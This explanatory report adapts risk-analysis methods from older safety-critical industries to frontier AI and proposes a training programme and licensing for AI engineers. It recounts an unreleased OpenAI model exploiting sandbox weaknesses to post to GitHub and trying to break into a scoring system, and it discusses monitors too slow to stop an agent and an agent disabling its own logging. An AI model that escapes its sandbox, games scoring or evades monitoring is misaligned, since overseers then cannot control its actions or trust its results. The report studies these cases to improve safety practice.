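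The most detailed attempt to put numbers on AI risk concerns cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models, each of a different attack. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. For example, 100 groups making ten attempts each, with a 2% chance of success and $1 million of damage per success, would cause $20 million of damage a year. If AI raised the chance of success to 3%, the damage would rise to $30 million.

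Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI would change each factor in one of the nine models. Language models standing in for experts made the estimates for the other eight. The estimates suggested that the AI systems of the time increased the expected damage in seven of the nine cases. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

The simulated experts generally predicted less extra damage than the human experts and were more certain of their estimates. If the simulated experts share a model, their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, for the same reason that ten copies counted as only 1.4 forecasters.

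### HAZOP and STPA

HAZOP and STPA carry over most easily because they don't require failure rates. A team needs a description of the system, its controls and what each is supposed to do. But Carlucci and colleagues object that HAZOP assumes clearly defined steps with a clear design intent and was not meant for an opponent who adapts. A general-purpose assistant has no single intended output from which to measure a deviation.

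The objection is weaker for the procedures around a model, because a team can analyze them without knowing how the model works inside. For example, if a monitor is supposed to alert an engineer within five minutes of a suspicious action, the team can ask what happens if there is no alert, a late alert, an alert about the wrong agent, or more alerts than the engineer can read.

Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA and two related methods to a coding agent inside a hypothetical frontier company, reconstructed from public documents. Safety staff and software engineers control the agent, which changes the company's code. One unsafe control action is a shutdown command that comes after the agent has already done harm. This can happen without any part breaking, because staff may be waiting for approval or the warning may be sitting in a queue. If an agent acts every ten seconds and the monitor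 takes 30 minutes to raise an alarm, the agent has taken 180 actions by then.

A check of the published safety policies for missing responsibilities found other gaps. The policies named someone who could widen an AI system's deployment before a full audit, but nobody with matching authority to narrow it, and nobody who could pause it. Real companies may have people in these roles, but outsiders cannot check.

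Another method, which looks at how normal work drifts, suggested a risk in model upgrades. A company might set its monitor's alarm thresholds for one model, then replace the model overnight without updating the thresholds. T2 similarly made each batch a third larger without reviewing the cooling.

The analysts found these possible dangers by reasoning, and nobody has confirmed them with data from inside a company. The analysts used language models to suggest some scenarios and warn that this could have influenced which ones they considered. They also accept that other analysts would probably produce a different list.

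AI tools that help with hazard analysis need the same scrutiny. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to such a tool and found that someone could steer its conclusions by tampering with the system description it reads. The tool could also email a report with unresolved errors. A team that relies on the tool's list of hazards could miss both problems, because the list covers the plant or aircraft, not the tool itself.

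### Safety cases

A safety case needs good evidence for each claim and must cover all the serious hazards. Suppose a developer argues that an agent cannot steal the company's model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The argument might need ten claims, such as that the network blocks large transfers and that the logs are complete. If the developer is 95% sure of each claim and the doubts are independent, the chance that all ten hold is only about 60%. To be 95% sure of the whole argument, the developer would need to be about 99.5% sure of each claim.

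Some arguments rely instead on several safeguards, any one of which would be enough. If the developer has a 10% doubt about each of three safeguards, the chance that all three fail is 1 in 1,000 only if the doubts are independent. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) identifies both the need for near-certainty and the assumption of independence as weaknesses in earlier attempts to quantify safety cases.

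Anthropic and Google DeepMind have begun to include safety cases in their safety policies, according to the same paper. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that safety cases for frontier AI are less effective because they depart from many of the basic methods of older safety-critical industries. Its worked example covers AI systems that help with weapons of mass destruction and AI systems that deceive their developers. No published result shows that writing a safety case has made an AI system safer, though writing one does require a developer to state which evidence supports which claim.

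### Do rough numbers help?

Murray and colleagues argue that risk estimates are better expressed in numbers than in words because numerical predictions are easier to prove wrong. If a risk model predicts that AI will multiply cyber damage by ten and the next year's losses hardly change, its makers know to revise it. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute. With numbers, experts can also see exactly where they disagree, and a company can compare a risk with a limit set in advance. The developers' current safety policies mostly measure what a model can do rather than how much harm it is likely to cause.

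The sceptics reply that there are no failure data to base the numbers on. Carlucci and colleagues point out that catastrophic loss of control has never happened, that there is no accepted way to divide it into steps, and that tests of whether a model is inclined to cause harm are still immature. They declined to rank the hazards they found, because rankings based on public information would give "a false impression of quantitative grounding".

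Supporters of quantification answer that other industries have estimated rare events without much data. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) gives the example of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which asks experts to estimate the risks of power plants. But nuclear experts can draw on decades of records for pumps and valves, and on well-understood physics. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the proper use and limits of expert estimates for frontier AI as underexplored.

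The two sides disagree less than they seem to. One of the sceptics, Jakub Kryś, also worked on the nine cyber models, and Carlucci and colleagues accept that cyberattacks have decades of data and an established breakdown into steps. They object to treating loss of control the same way, whereas Murray and colleagues intend their method to cover it.

Numerical risk estimates seem to carry over to frontier AI mainly when someone can check them. Companies suffer cyberattacks every year, so people will eventually notice from the records if an estimate of the damage is wrong. But an estimate that loss of control has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction without anyone noticing.

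An estimate that nobody can check may still be useful if it shows which assumption to test. In the LOPA example, one analyst could calculate a frequency of once in 1,000 years and another once in 14 years. Neither figure deserves much trust, but the difference comes entirely from their assumptions about how often the reviewer misses what the monitor misses, which the company can test. The calculation would do harm if a manager saw only the first figure and approved the release because it met the company's limit of once in 500 years.

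### Summary of the methods

| Method | Main assumption | Does it hold for frontier AI? | What to teach instead of the bare formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of three | Trials are independent and resemble use | Partly; repeated questions and attackers break it | Calculate how many failures a clean test still allows, then list situations the test left out |
| Reliability index | Known load and strength, with data on both | Not for the model's behaviour; often for review capacity | Use it for quantities the company can count |
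| LOPA | Safeguards fail independently | Not for copies of one model, and doubtful across models | Credit similar models once; measure overlap with planted attacks |
| Fault trees | A complete list of component failures | Not inside the model; partly for the software around it | Draw the surrounding system, and assume a capable agent will look for flaws |
| Probabilistic risk assessment | Usable frequencies for each step | Better for cyberattacks than for loss of control | Give ranges, and find the assumption that changes the answer most |
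| HAZOP | Defined steps with a clear purpose | For procedures such as alerts and releases | Apply guide words to the procedure, not to the model's general behaviour |
| STPA | A description of the controls and feedback | Yes, if the description matches what people really do | Use it largely as it is, and check the findings against company records |
| Safety cases | Sound evidence for every claim and no missing hazard | Seldom fully | Have someone outside the team attack the weakest claim |

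## Designing a training programme for frontier AI engineers

A frontier AI company could start a training programme now, because much of what its engineers need to learn about rare failures already exists in other branches of engineering. But nobody seems to have tested such a programme on AI engineers, so the evidence for each choice comes from other fields. A choice counts here as supported if studies with a comparison group found it improved learning, judgment or behaviour. It is plausible if the evidence is indirect, small or disputed, and a guess if nobody seems to have tested it. Even a supported choice may not prevent catastrophes, since accident records can hardly ever show that training prevented one.

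### Who should take the course

Frontier AI engineers come from mathematics, physics and other subjects as well as computing, so requiring an engineering degree would exclude many people who need the course. In the Law Gazette, the barrister Jacob Turner and the policy specialist Tristan Goodman propose regulating AI developers by what they do, as Britain does in finance, where the workforce has equally mixed backgrounds. A company could likewise require the course of everyone who trains, tests or monitors a frontier model or changes the software around it, and of the managers who approve releases. This is plausible, and including managers stops them from treating safety as something only their staff need to learn.

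Before starting the programme, engineers should be able to trace in the code how an AI agent gets its permissions. Everyone should pass a half-hour probability test asking, for example, how likely it is that a system that fails 1 time in 100 will pass 100 tests in a row (37%). Anyone who fails would take a short refresher first. Everyone should also have worked on one of the company's systems for about three months, though the exact period is a guess. The requirement is plausible because Chinese safety engineering graduates who knew too little chemistry struggled to see how dangerous a process could be.

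### Sixty hours in five parts

| Part | Hours | What people do | Evidence for the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail probability | 10 | Work out what a real test record leaves open | Plausible |
| Hazard analysis | 20 | Analyse a deployment the company is planning | Supported for hands-on practice, plausible for the techniques |
| Incident cases | 12 | Make decisions before learning the outcome | Plausible |
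| Release decision | 10 | Decide under a deadline, in assigned roles | Supported for judgment soon after training |
| Duty to report | 8 | Write a warning and send it to the right person | Plausible |

The division of hours is a guess. Hazard analysis gets the most time because people need practice on real systems to notice when two safeguards could fail from the same cause. No part is shorter than eight hours, because research integrity courses under five hours had smaller effects. Six hours a week for ten weeks would let people try each method at work before the next session, but that is also a guess.

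A company can test whether the course works by randomly assigning people to take it in the first or second year. About 63 people in each group would be enough to detect a moderate improvement. People who already approve releases should take it in the first year and be excluded from the random assignment, because leaving them untrained for another year would be too risky.

### Tail probability

The class starts with an old test record from its own company and calculates how many failures could still occur despite a clean result. It then decides where to test next.

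Suppose an agent has administrator access in one session out of 1,000, and the company can run 20,000 test sessions. If testers pick sessions at random, only about 20 will involve administrator access, and even if all 20 are clean, the failure rate with administrator access could still be as high as about 14%. If testers instead give the agent administrator access in half of the 20,000 sessions, a clean result lowers that upper limit to 0.03%, while the limit for ordinary sessions rises from 0.015% to 0.03%. Most people would accept that trade, but testers can make it only if they think of administrator access before testing.

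For the assessment, engineers get an unfamiliar test record and two hours to write a one-page note on how many failures in the first month of use would be consistent with the record, which situations the tests left out, and what the next 1,000 tests should cover. A year later, someone who does not know who took the course reads release documents written by engineers who took it and engineers who didn't, and counts how many in each group include this information. The method is plausible because people who read the odds of a rare loss take it more seriously than people who learn from a run of good outcomes. Nobody has tested whether the arithmetic changes release decisions.

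### Hazard analysis on a real deployment

Teams of four or five analyse a system that the company intends to deploy, such as an agent that will manage customers' databases. Each team should include someone who will operate the system and someone from another department. Gyenes reports one university's comment that process engineers sometimes miss simple design problems that people from other disciplines spot easily.

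The teams diagram who and what controls the agent and look for unsafe commands, as in STPA. They then apply HAZOP's guide words to the alert procedure, asking what happens if an alert comes late or not at all. Finally, they check whether any two safeguards depend on the same model, credentials or person.

Two teams should analyse the same deployment without seeing each other's work. If one finds 12 hazards, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists, they have found 16 between them. Ecologists estimate animal populations from this kind of overlap, and their formula gives a total of 12 × 10 / 6 = 20 hazards, so there are probably about four that neither team found. The true number is likely higher, because colleagues tend to overlook the same things. Using this estimate in training is speculative, but it at least shows a class that a long list can be incomplete.

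Engineers should do their own analysis before they see one written by AI. *The Competence Shadow* (2026), a paper on AI assistance in safety engineering, warns that engineers who start from an AI's draft may anchor on it, and that managers who see a draft appear in minutes may cut the time for thinking about unusual cases. It describes four ways in which AI output weakens safety reasoning and argues that their effects multiply. If each one left an engineer with 90% of their ability to find hazards, all four together would leave about 66%. The paper presents a theory and doesn't test it by experiment, so the case for starting by hand is plausible but not proven. Once engineers have their own list of hazards, an AI's draft is a useful check on it.

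The assessment uses ten design documents from an invented company. Eight contain a planted fault, such as a monitor and a reviewer built on the same model, or a shutdown that needs approval from someone who is unavailable after six. The other two are sound, to test for false alarms. A year later, the engineers get a new set with different faults. The AI developer also counts how many designs changed because of graduates' hazard analyses.

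### Incidents that would make good cases

The best recent case is probably an unreleased OpenAI model that got around several of its restrictions during internal use. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes OpenAI's report of what happened. The model had conflicting instructions about where to post the results of an experiment, one of which named GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Its test environment blocked access to the wider internet, so it spent an hour finding and using weaknesses in the environment until it could post there. In another task, it tried to break into the scoring system to see other models' private solutions. OpenAI paused the model's deployment and built new safeguards that assess a whole task, because steps that each look harmless can add up to something dangerous.

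A teacher could give the class the task instructions and a description of the test environment, and ask what might go wrong. The class would then read the log of the model's actions in ten-minute segments and decide after each one whether to interrupt the model. OpenAI's public account is short, so a teacher at another company would have to invent most of the log.

Other cases would teach different lessons:

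- The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 suits a session on the first day of an incident, when staff have to decide who leads the investigation and what outsiders may see.
- Developers built hundreds of AI tools for COVID-19 within months. Sharma (2025), a law professor at Fordham University, cites a review of 62 models that diagnosed the disease from chest images or predicted its course, which found none of them fit for clinical use. A class could look for the faults in the data before learning the verdict.
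- The US government restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 in June 2026, according to ARI's *The path for federal frontier AI governance*. A class could read the system cards, which are the companies' own reports on a model's abilities and risks, and decide on each release before hearing what the government did.

At least a third of the cases should be false alarms or releases that went well, or trainees will learn that the answer is always to stop. The company's own records are the best source of such cases. Including them and revealing the facts in stages are both plausible methods, but neither has been properly tested. The research integrity studies do support putting trainees in the decision-maker's position.

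Before learning the outcome of each case, engineers write down the probability that the warning sign is serious. The teacher scores each estimate by its squared error. Someone who says 80% gets a penalty of 0.04 if the danger was real and 0.64 if it was not, so the scoring penalises both constant alarm and constant calm. A year later, the engineers estimate probabilities for a new set of cases drawn from the company's recent near misses.

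### Where incident records are kept

Anyone can submit incidents to the AI Incident Database, a public collection that added fewer than 100 a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025, according to Globaia. Globaia keeps a smaller selection sorted by type of failure. The OECD runs a monitor, based on news reports, that listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December 2026. A recent entry is a lawsuit over the use of a product database to train ChatGPT, so a teacher would have to search through many events that have little to do with catastrophe.

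Journalists report only some incidents, and people submit only some of those to the AI Incident Database, as TIME points out. Near misses inside companies are the most useful for training but the least likely to appear in the database. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, but a theft of model weights or a loss of control generally counts only if it causes death or injury. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, that counts even without an injury, but only if it happens outside a test and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. Under this definition, OpenAI might not have had to report the model that reached GitHub.

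The state will publish yearly summaries from January 2027, but they will be anonymous, so a company needs its own file of near misses, with the original logs and messages. Companies could also exchange cases. Sharma notes that airlines were once as reluctant to share such information as AI companies are now, and that the airlines' professional associations now encourage it.

### Rehearsing a release

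In a role-play exercise, one person plays the manager who approves the release of an AI agent, and others play the safety lead, the product manager and the engineer on call. Six hours before the launch, a test report shows that the agent switched off its own logging in 2 of 5,000 sessions. At that rate, a million sessions a day would include about 400 without logs. The sales team has promised customers the launch, a competitor released its model yesterday, and the engineer who wrote the logging code is on a plane.

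The participants can release the agent, delay it or propose another option, such as launching without the tool that controls logging. Experienced chemical engineers often proposed solutions that nobody had offered them, and people need practice at doing this. A course could fit in three such exercises, each with a long discussion afterwards. In one of the three, releasing on time should be the right decision, and the participants should not know which one.

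Observers from outside the department score specific behaviours, such as whether anyone converted 2 in 5,000 into sessions per day, whether the team settled who could stop the launch, and whether someone wrote down the objection that the team overruled. Evidence supports rehearsal as a way to improve judgment and teamwork in the short term. The idea that the improvement lasts a year is a guess, so the company should test it at that point with an unannounced exercise, before any refresher. The refresher could start with each person spending ten minutes alone, which protected team skills in one laboratory experiment.

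### The duty to report

Trainees first argue about a case in which a manager overrules a warning, then read a code of ethics. This order is plausible because, in research integrity courses, teaching codes improved participants' knowledge but not their judgment.

They then learn how to report an incident. Frontier developers in California have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the National Law Review. Staff whose job includes managing these risks have legal protection when they report a serious danger. Other engineers can also use the state's portal, which accepts reports from the public, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. But this law does not give them the same protection, and they should know that before they report. Offices in other countries need a local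 version of this session.

Fear of punishment is reasonable. In a survey of IT professionals by BCS, the British professional body for computing, 13% said their employers had threatened them with discipline or dismissal if they reported ethical concerns about AI, according to Tech Monitor. An outside lawyer or a former regulator should therefore teach alongside any company lawyer, to answer questions that staff would not ask in front of their employer.

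For the assessment, trainees have an hour to write a warning to a director who has never heard of the system. They also say who should receive a warning in each of five situations, including one in which their own manager is the problem. A year later, the company sends a few test reports through its anonymous channel, times the replies, and surveys staff anonymously about whether they would use the channel. This part of the programme is plausible because surveys link ethics training to acting on a problem.

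### Who should teach it

Most people who teach process safety have never lived through an explosion, just as nobody has lived through a catastrophe caused by a frontier model. But they do need to know how the work goes wrong in practice. Gyenes reports that universities gave a shortage of competent staff, and lecturers who had never worked in industry, as reasons why some departments do not teach process safety.

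No single teacher is likely to know enough, so a process safety or aviation engineer, who knows hazard analysis and debriefing, could share the course with one of the company's own engineers, who knows the systems and preferably has handled an incident. This pairing is a guess. Well-prepared case studies can make up for some of the teachers' lack of experience, and at least three of the universities in Gyenes's survey had adapted interactive ones from the Institution of Chemical Engineers' Safety Centre. Outside evaluators would make good guest teachers because they have seen problems at more than one company.

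### Keeping the material current

Civil engineers revise their list of required knowledge every eight years, which is far too slow for AI. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes a national body that would test frontier models and update its tests about every three months. Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, which the body would oversee.

Quarterly revision is a reasonable guess for the course's cases and system diagrams. The teaching on probability and on whether safeguards fail together will change much less. One person should be responsible for the course and replace at least two cases each quarter. After every major model release, that person should also check whether the hazard exercise still describes how the company works. OpenAI found that its existing tests had missed the risks of agents that work on one task for hours, and a course written before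 that finding would probably have missed them too.

### Four ways to make it compulsory

| Method | Whom it reaches | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| University accreditation | Future graduates of accredited degrees | Misses current staff and many researchers; takes years |
| Individual licence | Anyone doing work that the law reserves for licence holders | Needs a new law and an agreed examination |
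| Voluntary certification | People who want it | The people who need it most may not apply |
| Duty on the company | Everyone in the roles it covers, in any country | Depends on the company to run it honestly |

Senate Bill 53 already provides the quickest route to making the course mandatory in California, because it requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish. If a company's framework said that nobody may approve a release without passing the course, breaking that rule could bring a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The company could still drop the rule by publishing a revised framework with its reasons for the change. The law covers only developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a company that reached the frontier with less computing would not be covered. According to ARI, a US policy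 group, no law or proposal as of mid-2026 required a developer's safety practices to be adequate.

### Proposals to license AI engineers

Sharma has made the most detailed proposal. Engineers who build commercial AI products would need a federal licence, which a board could suspend or revoke for careless work. The board would include members of the public, and degrees would have to cover safety, security and ethics. Sharma argues that a licence would protect engineers who refuse unsafe orders, just as a hospital can't make a doctor see twice as many patients if that would be malpractice. According to Fordham, the policy adviser David Evan Harris mentioned the proposal at a US Senate subcommittee hearing.

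Sharma's proposal would leave out people who work in research labs, on the grounds that they are not building systems for the public. This is a serious gap for catastrophic risk. The OpenAI model that reached GitHub was unreleased, so a licence limited to commercial products might not have covered the people who ran it.

Professional bodies have made similar proposals. NSPE wants people who design, deploy or oversee AI that directly affects public safety to meet the same standards as licensed engineers. BCS has argued that chartered status, its senior qualification, should become a licence to practise in fields such as AI. UKAuthority's *BCS advocates that unethical tech leaders should be struck off* reports that BCS can expel a member but cannot stop that person from working. In a YouGov poll for BCS, 82% of more than 2,000 British adults wanted people in high-impact AI roles to register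 and meet independent standards, but only 50% wanted a body such as BCS to uphold them. Both organisations could gain members and influence from these rules, and the poll doesn't show whether the rules would work.

*AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say* (Suskind, 2025) proposes an oath like the one doctors take. An oath is easy to introduce, but it would probably do little alone, since a brief look at a code of ethics did not change software developers' answers.

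Hassabis models the proposed testing body on FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (Constellation Research, 2026) notes that FINRA also licenses individuals, but Hassabis would have the new body test models and only encourage companies to vet key staff. Such a body could easily add a training requirement. Critics of FINRA doubt that it is strict enough with the firms that fund it. Kahn cites a former enforcement chief who said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay occasional fines than to comply. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wants independent audits and a clear plan for moving from voluntary to mandatory rules.

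### Objections

Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, notes that there is little agreement on what AI developers owe the public, but thinks a professional standard of care can suit a field where experts disagree, because it accepts a range of practices above a minimum level of competence. Because society does not yet depend on AI work as it does on other software, Choi would for now make developers pay for the harm they cause, whether or not they were careless. Later, courts could apply a professional standard to the parts of the work that remain a matter of judgment. Sharma wants AI engineering to become a profession now, arguing that a young field needs a profession to make it settle on standards, and that medicine also uses drugs without always knowing why they work. But Sharma's own example of a good standard, the American manual of mental disorders, took thousands of experts six years, and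 frontier models change much faster than that. The lack of agreement is a strong objection to a licensing examination, which has to mark answers right or wrong, but a weaker one to a course, which can teach people how to check unsettled claims.

Many researchers have no engineering degree, and some work outside the United States. Choosing trainees by the work they do would include those without a degree. An American licence would not reach a researcher in London or Beijing, but a company can train its staff in every office. Neither a licence nor company training would reach everyone who can modify a freely available model. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* raises this problem as an objection to licensing AI in general.

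AI now writes much of the code, so it is less clear what an engineer's signature means. Someone who approves 200 AI-written changes in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) argues that licences certify human judgment and cannot describe work done by a machine. It suggests certifying a particular way of working with AI, auditing the process, or making the person who signs fully liable. The first two seem more useful for preventing accidents, because liability does not give a reviewer more time. This problem also strengthens the case for hazard analysis, since an engineer who can't read every change can still check which changes the AI may make without approval.

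An individual duty means little if managers can overrule the engineer, as they did before the Challenger launch. Sharma thinks a licence would give engineers the power to refuse, but reports that American medical boards are short of staff and money and that the public often sees their discipline as slow and secretive. A company could fire an engineer long before a board ruled on the case. Turner and Goodman propose rules for individuals, companies and AI systems together, which seems right. At a minimum, managers should take the same course, and the company should record every safety objection they overrule.

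Credentials can also protect established companies. Sharma concedes that many licences are excessive, citing a finding that American cosmetologists need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. As safeguards, Sharma suggests having equal numbers of practitioners and non-practitioners on the licensing board and letting competition authorities police it. Sixty hours of training for 2,000 engineers would take about 60 working years, which a large company can manage. A start-up with 20 engineers would need 1,200 hours and would also have to write the material. Large developers could publish their courses for smaller ones to use free, and any legal duty to provide training could apply only to companies above a certain size.

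### Signs that the programme is failing

The clearest sign that hazard analysis has become paperwork is that engineers complete the forms but the designs don't change. If a company expects about one analysis in ten to lead to a change, the chance that 40 in a row lead to none is about 1.5%. Either the designs are much better than expected, or the analyses come too late to affect them. A manager who knows about this measure can order trivial changes, so someone has to read a sample of them.

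It is also a bad sign if everyone passes the assessments at the first attempt, or if rehearsals always end in the decision the most senior person wanted. Hazard analyses from different teams may start to use the same phrases, which suggests that an AI is writing them and people are adding little. Release approvers may send deputies to the course instead of attending. The company may replace the rehearsals with a video as a launch approaches, when people most need practice at resisting a deadline.

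A sudden fall in near-miss reports after the company has punished someone for speaking up is a bad sign too.
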